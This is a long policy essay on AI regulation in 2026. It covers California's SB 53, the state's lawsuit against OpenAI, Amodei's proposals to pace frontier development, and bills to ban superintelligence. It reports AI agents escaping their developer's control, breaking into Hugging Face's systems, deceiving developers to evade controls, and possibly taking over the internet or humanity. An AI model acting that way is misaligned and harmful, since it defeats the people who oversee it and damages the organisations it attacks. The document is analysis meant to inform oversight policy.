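Amodei made the case for these laws in his January 2026 essay, arguing that legislators should begin with transparency because nobody yet knew how serious the risk of losing control was or which rules would reduce it. Disclosure would gradually supply the evidence, and legislators could then write stricter rules for the dangers that proved real. Meanwhile, compliance would cost little, and small companies would be exempt. Anthropic supported SB 53, as did several groups worried about AI going rogue, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*.

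The best argument for SB 53 is probably that it has already passed. In the earlier comparison, which started from a 20 per cent risk, a ban cut the expected risk by 0.36 percentage points after allowing for its low chance of adoption. SB 53 needs no such allowance, so it would match the ban by removing 1.8 per cent of that 20 per cent risk.

It is hard to say whether SB 53 removes even that much. It could do so directly, if companies took more care because they had to publish their assessments and could be sued for lying about them, or indirectly, by making stronger laws more likely. The direct effect on superintelligence is probably small, since a company that does not know how to control such a system will not learn how by describing its methods. Most of the case for SB 53 therefore depends on the indirect effect, and on whether the evidence and the stronger laws come in time.

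### SB 53 and the Hugging Face break-in

The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was the first major test of SB 53, which had taken effect six months earlier. Nobody had died or been injured, and OpenAI did not have to report the attack. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports.

SB 53 covers one kind of incident without physical harm, in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. KQED reports that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That is arguable, because the law exempts only evaluations designed to elicit such deception, and ExploitGym measured hacking skill. But the deception would also have to show that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased, which a company can easily dispute.

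Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. This is plausible because the bill counted a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested as an incident if this raised the risk of critical harm. The bill would also have required audits, which OpenAI's outside investigators could carry out only by invitation. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state policy by about two years.

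OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July, and the public learned more from that voluntary statement than it would have from a report under SB 53, because the state keeps those reports confidential. Unannounced incidents are the greater problem. A transparency law ought to show how often models escape, but KQED points out that nobody in government can tell how often this has happened at companies that kept quiet about it.

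It is also hard to check whether companies follow the rules that do apply. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The state's first yearly summary of incidents is due by January 2027, and it will not name the companies. So far the law has produced little public evidence of the kind Amodei hoped for, and the evidence that alarmed legislators came from Hugging Face, OpenAI and the outside investigators.

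### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. The cover of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws, neither of them about AI. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other law covers public nuisances, which interfere with rights that a whole community shares, and states have used such laws against polluters.

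Bonta alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its precautions. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident does not cover incidents the company fails to notice.

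The complaint also states that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta's office learned the higher figure during an investigation in which it used subpoenas, and the complaint accuses OpenAI of still withholding most of the details. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports an OpenAI spokesperson's reply that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

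Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. He also seeks $2,500 from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and its business arm, for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $400,000. It could be far larger if the court counted every customer whom OpenAI misled, as California courts have sometimes done in consumer cases. The court order would matter more than the money, because a judge could forbid OpenAI to run certain tests until its safeguards improved, whereas SB 53 provides only for fines.

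The suit complicates the arguments on both sides of the disclosure debate. It suggests that California could act against a dangerous developer without SB 53, and perhaps more forcefully. But much of the complaint compares OpenAI's promises with its conduct, including its failure to follow its internal policies. Bonta could make that comparison because OpenAI had publicly described its safeguards, as SB 53 requires every large developer to do. Published promises can help a state punish a company after an accident, but they would be of no use after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

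### How quickly legislators are tightening the rules

Newsom's office defended SB 53 after the attack by saying the law "was designed to be updated". The law does require a state department to review its definitions, including the compute threshold, every year. But the department can only recommend changes, so lowering the threshold as training methods improve would still take a new law.

The first pressure for changes came from OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53. In August it asked California to strengthen the law by having developers monitor models during training and evaluation for signs that they might break into other organisations' systems (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the head of a company that sells AI control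 systems says that the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but that the safeguards might be necessary anyway. The concern about small companies applies mainly if legislators also lower the revenue threshold.

In September Newsom signed two laws on outside auditors. One sets criteria for organisations that assess AI systems, and the other requires a public register of auditors by 1 January 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Christiano puts the chance of a takeover over a three-year period at about 50% if nobody slows development, and the register's deadline falls more than two years into that period. This timetable would be normal for most industries, but it looks very slow if Christiano is even roughly right.

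Newsom went much further on 18 November, when his administration published recommendations for a new law. The recommendations, set out in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would have the state write baseline safety standards and require companies to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and release. Officials could cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement and, in an emergency, order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model.

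The plan would restore the outside checks and shutdown capability that Newsom vetoed in 2024, and add powers that SB 1047 did not include. A strict cap on recursive self-improvement would stop one of the developments that campaigners for a halt fear most, at least for companies under the state's jurisdiction. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

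Defenders of the gradual approach can fairly say that a modest law should come first and tougher proposals should follow once the danger is clearer, as happened here. Campaigners can answer that the legislature has not yet passed those proposals, and that an attack prompted them, not the disclosures under SB 53. Wiener now supports slowing development at the leading companies but has not called for a pause. He told Mission Local that "the genie is out of the bottle", because anyone can already download powerful models, many of them from abroad.

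### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress could override any AI law California passes, and SB 53 explicitly does not apply where federal law overrides it. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to include a moratorium on state AI rules in President Trump's main spending bill, Government Technology reported, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order alone cannot repeal a state law, and SB 53 took effect on schedule a few weeks later.

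The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in the autumn of 2026. Some opponents of state rules want one for reasons unrelated to protecting the industry. Ro Khanna, a member of Congress who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he did not regret his opposition, because he would rather have a federal institute regulate reinforcement learning, the training method he blames for the break-in. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* reports that OpenAI has also asked Congress for mandatory national rules. A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated would override some state laws.

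A strong national law would be better than California's, because a developer could not avoid it by moving to another state. But a federal law could also override the state laws and put little in their place. Newsom has asked Congress to treat California's framework as a minimum that other states could exceed. If California adopts the November plan, pressure for a federal override will probably grow, because companies would have more reason to fight a state power to shut down models or cap recursive self-improvement than a duty to publish reports.

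## Proposals from laboratory leaders in 2026 to slow the frontier

In January 2026 Amodei thought legislators should begin with disclosure. By the end of November he wanted Congress to limit how quickly companies can use AI to build better AI. He explained the change in three essays, asking for more in each. Critics who want a halt thought even his last proposal far too weak, because it would let companies keep developing superintelligence and delay them only slightly.

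### Testing models like aircraft

The first essay, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, appeared in June. Amodei wrote that transparency laws and export controls on chips were "not enough", although for years they had seemed like the only possible measures. He now had stronger evidence of danger, above all from Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had shown how seriously frontier models could threaten computer security. He expected biological dangers to follow soon and thought that serious loss of control might come soon after.

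He wanted the government to regulate frontier models roughly as the FAA regulates aircraft. Outside testers would examine every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three arrive sooner. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block the deployment of any model that posed unacceptable risks. Companies would also have to protect their models from theft and report safety incidents promptly.

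The essay does not make clear who would bear the burden of proof. Amodei wrote that models should have to meet "high standards of safety", which suggests that a company must show its model is safe. But he also described a power to block models that the government has found too risky, which would put the burden on officials. That power covers only deployment, so a company could still train a dangerous model, although the government would have test results on the model's ability to automate research.

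Amodei accepted that the most powerful systems might one day resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aeroplanes and would then need stricter rules, but he did not want to write those rules yet. He wanted democracies to form a coalition whose members share advanced chips with each other and deny them to adversaries. He thought a country three years behind in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines.

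### The employees' letter

At the end of July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading laboratories published an open letter. Mowshowitz reproduces it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and counts 1,224 signatures. The signatories warned that automated research could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

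Amodei signed the letter, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. An early count found signatures from about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Mowshowitz noted that Elon Musk's xAI was conspicuously missing.

Nate Soares of MIRI welcomed the letter as progress but thought it far too mild. He objected to its opening line, that AI "could help create a dramatically better future". If experts disagreed over whether a bridge's chance of disaster was 2 to 20 per cent or more than 90 per cent, he wrote, officials would close it at once, and engineers who began by praising its effect on commuting would impress nobody. He also saw little use in "security measures" and "oversight" once AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. He would have asked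 for the option to stop before automated research ran out of control.

Mowshowitz preferred Soares's wording but thought the letter would have lost many signatures if it had used the word "stop". The letter was written so that people could sign it whether they wanted an immediate slowdown or only thought one might someday be necessary. The signatures are therefore useful evidence of how many insiders are worried, but much weaker evidence that they would support a particular limit.

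ControlAI had already warned against reading too much into such statements. In early June, Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote that the world should have the option of slowing AI development, and several news outlets reported that Anthropic wanted a pause. In *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, ControlAI accused both companies of using vague language to reassure people who fear AI while promising investors rapid progress. When CNN asked Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, whether the company wanted the industry to slow down or pause, he began by saying, "We're going to keep building it." ControlAI predicted that the companies' behavior would change little.

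### The September essay

Amodei had previously described slowing down as an option, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) he said that companies must do it. First, he said, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work to build their successors. Second, the Hugging Face break-in had shown how badly a swarm of agents could behave. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also said that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

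He still thought the 2023 call for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thought researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them another year or two before models reached critical levels of ability.

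This is a good answer to the question of what anyone would do during a pause, but it also supports a halt. If today's models can keep safety researchers busy for years, they do not need stronger ones yet. Amodei's reasons for continuing therefore mostly do not depend on what safety researchers need. He gives three in the November essay: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Only the last conflicts with Yudkowsky's view of the technical problem, and Amodei argues for it least.

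The September plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with governments helping because some of these agreements would be legally difficult. Finally, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

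### The five principles of Part 2

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* followed on 30 November, with an outline for a federal law built on five principles:

1. **Risk assessment.** Developers would have to assess the dangers of their models. Anthropic has long supported such a duty for models on commercial release, and SB 53 already contains a version of it.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Developers would have to submit to tests and audits. The June essay describes the kind Amodei has in mind, in which qualified outsiders look for specific dangers.
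3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders would work inside each company with an employee's access. Under the September plan, they would check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve the abilities of later ones. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and a regulator could lengthen the wait substantially.
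5. **Pacing the frontier.** Companies would develop AI at a rate that leaves enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

The speed limit is the most important addition. Unlike licensing before release, it restricts how companies use a new model internally. Amodei needed to specify which internal uses to restrict, because companies have used AI for years in routine tasks such as writing code to filter training data. At the other extreme, models might design their successors with no human involvement or understanding. He calls this "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement). He says AI may soon be capable of it and thinks any company would be wrong to attempt it.

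According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei wants a federal law to serve mainly as a minimum standard that states could exceed in most areas. He also wants companies that comply with it to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed on both points.

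Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait than the one Amodei recommends that the law require. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei called the wait an experiment, said Anthropic might lengthen it, and argued that even a short wait prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop the next generation.

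The six-week delay Anthropic announced in the same essay is the larger concession. It applies to pre-training, the long first stage of making a model, so it delays both the creation and the release of a more capable system. Lotz quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

### How much time a waiting period would gain

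A 60-day wait for a new model delays progress by less than 60 days, because researchers can keep using the previous one. Suppose they work twice as fast with the new model as with no AI, and 1.8 times as fast with the old one. During the wait they would do 108 days' worth of unaided work instead of 120, a difference they could make up in six days once they had the new model. The delay is longer if each model is a big improvement on the last, and it adds up over several generations.

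Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the total delay using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group that studies how quickly AI might advance. They found that a 60-day wait after each new model would delay superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day wait by 37 days. Both fall far short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped for in September. If the delay kept growing at about the same rate with longer waits, a one-year delay would require waiting roughly six months after each model. Any such forecast is uncertain, but another forecasting model would probably have to assume much larger jumps between generations of AI to reach a very different answer.

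Olle Häggström made a rougher estimate that was more generous to Anthropic. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he assumed that six more generations of models would lead to a system the company could no longer stop, and that all progress would cease during each wait. Six 14-day waits would then delay that system by 84 days. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September plan to slowing down to 50. Häggström wants the driver to stop, and after reading Part 2 he revised the plan's speed from 50 to 85.

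Häggström also objects to the conditions Amodei attaches. Anthropic has not promised to wait 60 days unless its competitors have to do so too. Häggström thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever its rivals do. He supports a proposal known as SURA ("Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness"), under which a laboratory would halt alone and publicly explain why. Amodei would probably reply, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause, that rivals would carry on. Whether they would depends partly on how governments and employees at rival companies reacted to such a dramatic step, and no leading laboratory has tried it.

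A longer legally required wait would answer some of this criticism, and Amodei's proposal would allow one. But the regulator would have to be willing to impose it. The regulator would also have to decide which models are "significantly" more capable and which research is meant to improve abilities rather than safety, and companies would have strong reasons to dispute both decisions.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

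Critics gained another reason to doubt Anthropic's commitment on 16 October, when *Politico* published a confidential draft of a federal bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. Three people who knew of the effort had described it to *Politico*, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026).

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the draft bill's terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than a billion dollars in damage. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report any such imminent risk. The companies they evaluate could pay them, as long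 as the payment did not depend on the results.

An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented proposals the company had been making openly since June. However, the draft is weaker than Amodei's June essay in several ways.

| | Amodei's June essay | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers that could justify blocking a model | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, automated research | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, a model evading its developer's controls |
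| Level of risk required | "Unacceptable" | Foreseeable and imminent, with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than 1 billion dollars in damage |
| Evaluators | A government agency, or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects | Private evaluators who register with the Commerce Department |

The word "imminent" in the draft matters more for the risk of extinction than the size of the harm, which TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) put in its headline. The figures are the same as in SB 53, and any disaster that threatened humanity would far exceed them. But a model that helps to design a dangerous successor may pose no imminent danger itself, even if the successor could kill everyone a year later, so officials would find it very hard to block under this draft. Its list also omits automated research, the danger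 that most worried Amodei in September.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls Anthropic's draft "much weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. He argues that Anthropic's draft might even make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. A law that lists the only grounds on which officials can block a model could stop them from acting on other grounds or using the informal influence they already have over releases. Hashim also fears that Congress might pass the weaker bill and then consider the matter closed.

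Gold (2026) reports in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the leak put Anthropic on the defensive. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the company soon said the wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Six weeks later Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than Congress in most areas. Campaigners can fairly conclude that public pressure moved the company, and that a company's private lobbying is a better guide to what it will accept than an essay by its chief executive.

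### Amadori's three filters

Alex Amadori of ControlAI thinks even a much stricter version of Amodei's plan would fail. He argues in *The Three Filters* that any plan for surviving superintelligence has to avoid war between nuclear powers, extinction, and permanent rule by whoever wins the race. He wrote it in a personal capacity, though his views mostly match his employer's.

Amadori argues that a country or company with a controllable superintelligence could easily defeat all its rivals, so everyone in the race has reason to move faster than is safe. He reasons that cutting one more corner probably won't cause a disaster by itself and might win the race, so each competitor keeps cutting corners until even the least careful is too frightened to go on. He sees no reason to expect them to stop while it is still safe, because states also fear that an enemy will destroy them if they slow down.

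A government that expects its rival to win the AI race would believe its survival was at stake. It might begin with spying and sabotage, but these may not be enough against a well-protected project. Amadori expects that it would then attack the rival's electrical grid, support a coup or invade, any of which could lead to nuclear war. He thinks people who favour an AI race with China have not followed their reasoning to this conclusion.

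Competing companies will make AI only as safe as it has to be for customers to use it. Programmers will put up with a system that sometimes cheats, as long as they usually catch it. Companies can fix faults that have already caused trouble, but they cannot learn this way about a task that AI has never done, such as running AI research on its own. Amadori adds that safety research tends to speed up the race. Abilities are easier to measure than safety, so engineers can turn a new insight into a more capable system faster than into a safer one.

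Amadori expects that if a careful company solves the safety problem and is about to win, its government will take over the project, probably in secret and under military control, or a foreign state will steal it. Whoever ends up in charge could watch everyone, put down all opposition and never lose power. Even a democracy would probably treat this as a national emergency, which would give the executive branch great power and little oversight.

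Amadori concludes that the only adequate response is worldwide coordination strong enough to stop or slow progress towards superintelligence, combined with public understanding of why this is necessary. Safety research could then proceed without a race.

Amodei's June essay appeared a few hours after Amadori's, and Amadori soon responded that it failed all three tests. He wrote that its central problem was that it proposed restricting deployment, when governments need to restrict development worldwide. He argued that a coalition of democracies trying to stay ahead would still have to cut corners to win, and so could build a superintelligence that kills everyone. Its adversaries would also still have reason to attack before it gained a decisive lead. One reader objected that Amodei had called for compulsory audits and a power to block models, and asked what the essay had missed apart from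 dangerous models that companies use only internally. Amadori answered that this was a large omission, and that the essay also did not deal with war or permanent rule.

The criticism about permanent rule is somewhat unfair, because Amodei spent part of the June essay on how governments might abuse AI. He proposed banning fully autonomous weapons within the United States and wanted checks on companies as well as the state. Those rules would help against a government with powerful but ordinary AI. They would do much less in the case Amadori has in mind, where a government has a superintelligence and could ignore a court.

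Part 2 partly answers the objection about development. A waiting period restricts what companies may do with a model before release, and the pre-training delay postpones building one. But the law would apply only in the United States. Amodei hopes for coordination with China and has praised a new hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents, but he still wants to deny China advanced chips. By Amadori's reasoning, this leaves China with most of its reasons to race.

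### Whether a ban would face the same pressures

The most serious objection from Amadori's readers was that a ban is just as vulnerable to competition as the plans he rejects. They argued that if superintelligence is so valuable, someone will try to build it in secret, and the winner will be a group willing to break international law. Amadori replied that governments that understood the danger would treat a secret project almost as an act of war, and would do whatever was necessary to make sure nobody had one. He conceded that a secret project could succeed if the checks were less effective than governments believed.

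This reply depends on effective checks, which MIRI's draft treaty tries to specify, and on governments coming to share Amadori's view of superintelligence. Governments that did not share it would probably not agree to a ban. The objection is therefore weaker against a ban that governments have sincerely adopted than against the prospect of their adopting one.

Another reader argued that the danger would grow as computing became cheaper, because small states and private groups would eventually be able to attempt what only great powers can do now. The reader thought a pause was possible but an indefinite ban was not. Amadori agreed that a ban would not solve the problem forever, but he thought this difficulty was decades away and that people could use the time to find an answer. His position is therefore closer to a very long pause than to a permanent ban.

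Others thought a single laboratory might gain a decisive lead before anyone noticed, and might also know how to make its system safe. Amadori considered this extremely unlikely, and wrote that even if it happened, one company would rule the world, which he did not regard as success. Several readers found him generally overconfident, and one complained that he underrated how cautious and slow real governments are. Such caution would make a pre-emptive war less likely, but also make a worldwide ban harder to achieve.

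Amadori's claim that all safety research speeds up the race also met with a good counterexample. A tool that locates a model's knowledge of bomb-making would help engineers remove it, but wouldn't help them teach the model calculus. If safety research can be separated from other research in this way, Anthropic's 14-day wait makes sense, because the company can use a new model for safety work without also using it to improve abilities. If Amadori is right, the two often can't be separated in practice.

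### Who sets the pace

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, objects less to the speed Amodei proposes than to Amodei's role in choosing it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine, but notes that it had not led Amodei to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. He argues that the proposals would all benefit Anthropic, which was ahead in the race and already did much of what it wanted the government to require of others. He adds that Anthropic could revise its plans whenever they became inconvenient.

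Karpf is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the law requires banks to admit those supervisors, and banks face heavy fines. Evaluators at an AI company might earn a fifth as much as the people at the next desk and would be tempted to apply for a job there. If the industry paid them as well as its own staff, they would depend on the companies they were checking. Karpf compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron.

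METR's account of the Hugging Face investigation gives this worry some support, since METR admitted that its need for good relations with companies had affected parts of its drafting. But outsiders can see things that a company might not publish. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei's admission about Anthropic's long safety reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". METR began working inside Anthropic after an agreement in October. In November it found that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, The Straits Times reports. This finding helps in judging how close recursive self-improvement is. Part 2 also partly answers Karpf's objection by calling for a law requiring embedded evaluators.

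Other laboratories' responses have been friendly but cautious. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both reacted favourably to the September essay. OpenAI has since allowed a limited form of embedded evaluation, according to *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It has also published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested this as a measure for pacing. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so a falling score indicates progress. A shared measure could help governments limit the pace of development, but OpenAI has not said that it will observe such a limit, and none of these steps commits a rival to a waiting period.

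Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described the reception of Part 2 outside Anthropic as chilly. Mowshowitz supported much of the proposed law but thought that Amodei had asserted rather than argued that careful work could make the risks very small. Amodei hopes that competitors will feel pressure to copy good practices at Anthropic, in what he calls a "race to the top", but he concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz thinks the benefit is not worth the acceleration if the best practices are still "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. The bill in Congress from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar to prohibit superintelligence would go much further than anything Amodei has proposed.

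### The case for a slowdown that companies accept

The best defence of Amodei's plan is that parts of it have already begun. Anthropic postponed its next training run without waiting for a law or a treaty, and used the time to move staff into security work and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. This is a modest step, but it is more than ControlAI predicted in June. It is also a practical example for people who doubt that companies would use a delay well.

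Starting soon matters a lot if superintelligence is as close as Christiano thinks. A treaty that took three years to negotiate might well come too late, whereas Congress could require a waiting period in 2027, and the leading American companies might not fight it. If such a law would remove 3 per cent of a 20 per cent risk and had a 60 per cent chance of adoption, it would cut the expected risk by 0.36 percentage points. That is the same reduction as from the illustrative ban, which has a 2 per cent chance of adoption.

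A four-month delay may well remove less than 3 per cent of the risk. If Amodei is right that current models offer a wealth of safety lessons, four extra months at the most dangerous stage could help a good deal. If Yudkowsky is right that the problem may take decades, the delay would achieve almost nothing, and its only real benefit would be to make a longer stop possible. Evaluators inside the companies could help with this by checking whether staff were using a new model for forbidden research, since governments would need people with the same access and skills to enforce a halt.

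## The call to prohibit superintelligence and the bills that would do it

The laboratory leaders' plans would slow work on superintelligence without stopping it. Hinton, Bengio and Russell had already asked for more in October 2025, when they signed the Future of Life Institute's one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The signatories would lift it only once scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and once the public strongly supports building it. The following March, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted the sentence in a draft bill to halt the construction of AI data centres.

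The Statement answers much of the charge that scientists ask for too little. The 2023 letter set a minimum length for the pause but no test for when development could resume. The Statement's prohibition has no end date, and its two conditions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to build superintelligence. A broad consensus need not include everyone, but it would be hard to claim one without Hinton and Bengio, who do not think anyone can yet control such a system. The other condition, public support, resembles the collective consent that Häggström asks for, and technical progress alone could not satisfy it.

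These conditions are close to the ones MIRI's chief executive and PauseAI had set two years earlier, so the three scientists and the campaigners agree that nobody should build superintelligence soon. They may still disagree about how early to stop development.

The Statement would prohibit only superintelligence itself, so a laboratory could train one stronger model after another and comply until one turned out to be superintelligent. MIRI and PauseAI would stop the training of the most powerful general systems well before that point. The Statement also has no legal definition of superintelligence, no deadline for governments and no means of enforcement.

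A month later MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that tries to fill these gaps. It would postpone superintelligence until people have developed proper safeguards, which could take decades. MIRI's researchers present it partly as what governments should do if the chance of extinction is "only" 10 per cent.

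### Bengio at the UN Security Council

Signing one sentence commits a scientist to little, so what signatories ask of governments is better evidence of what they want. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, delivered on 23 September 2026, Bengio said that AI companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions". He rejected the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race, saying that the race results from their own choices. He said they could slow down, but that governments should not count on it.

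He wanted states to agree that no company or country should develop an AI system that could cause large-scale harm. His more specific requests were:

- proof from developers, to independent experts, that a system is safe to train and safe to deploy
- licences for frontier AI, as for medicines, aircraft and nuclear power
- compulsory liability insurance
- monitoring and reporting of all security incidents, with a common definition of an AI incident
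- joint work on AI that is "safe by design", backed by international agreements.

Bengio's proposal would work as a halt if governments applied it strictly, since by his own account no company has a convincing way to make its systems safe, though he did not use the words "pause" or "ban". The proposal also covers more than the Statement, because a system could cause large-scale harm long before it was superintelligent. It is somewhat stricter than his 2023 testimony, in which the check before training was a documented safety analysis reviewed by auditors.

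Bengio did not say plainly that, on present evidence, training should stop. He left the diplomats to work that out. A government could adopt his wording, accept a set of passed tests as proof, and license the next model within weeks. Anyone who wants a halt has good reason to wish he had been explicit.

The insurance requirement would help more with accidents than with extinction. An insurer that feared a swarm of agents might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage would charge heavily for coverage or refuse it, and either would push a company to be more careful. But no insurer would have to pay out after human extinction, so a premium based on expected claims would leave out that risk.

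The Security Council can bind states, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto a resolution. President Trump had told the General Assembly that week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. The day before Bengio spoke, Trump said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

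### The Sanders-Casar bill

On the day of Bengio's speech, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in Washington. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI development.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines a system as superintelligence if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

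The ban extends to any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six of these traits, according to *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) in the libertarian magazine Reason. One is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Others, according to Roll Call, are a system's ability to deceive humans, modify its own functions, and help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one listed trait. Unlike a licensing requirement for public release, it would also stop a company from using such a system internally.

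The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had set safety rules and a process for reviewing models. From then on the bill would work much like a licensing law:

1. A company submits a plan to the department before it develops an advanced system.
2. The department monitors the system for dangerous abilities at every stage and supervises their removal.
3. The company gets final approval before releasing the system to the public.
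4. If anyone builds a superintelligence despite the ban, the department supervises its destruction.

People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution. Even a company that could ignore the million-dollar fines in California's SB 53 would have to take this penalty seriously.

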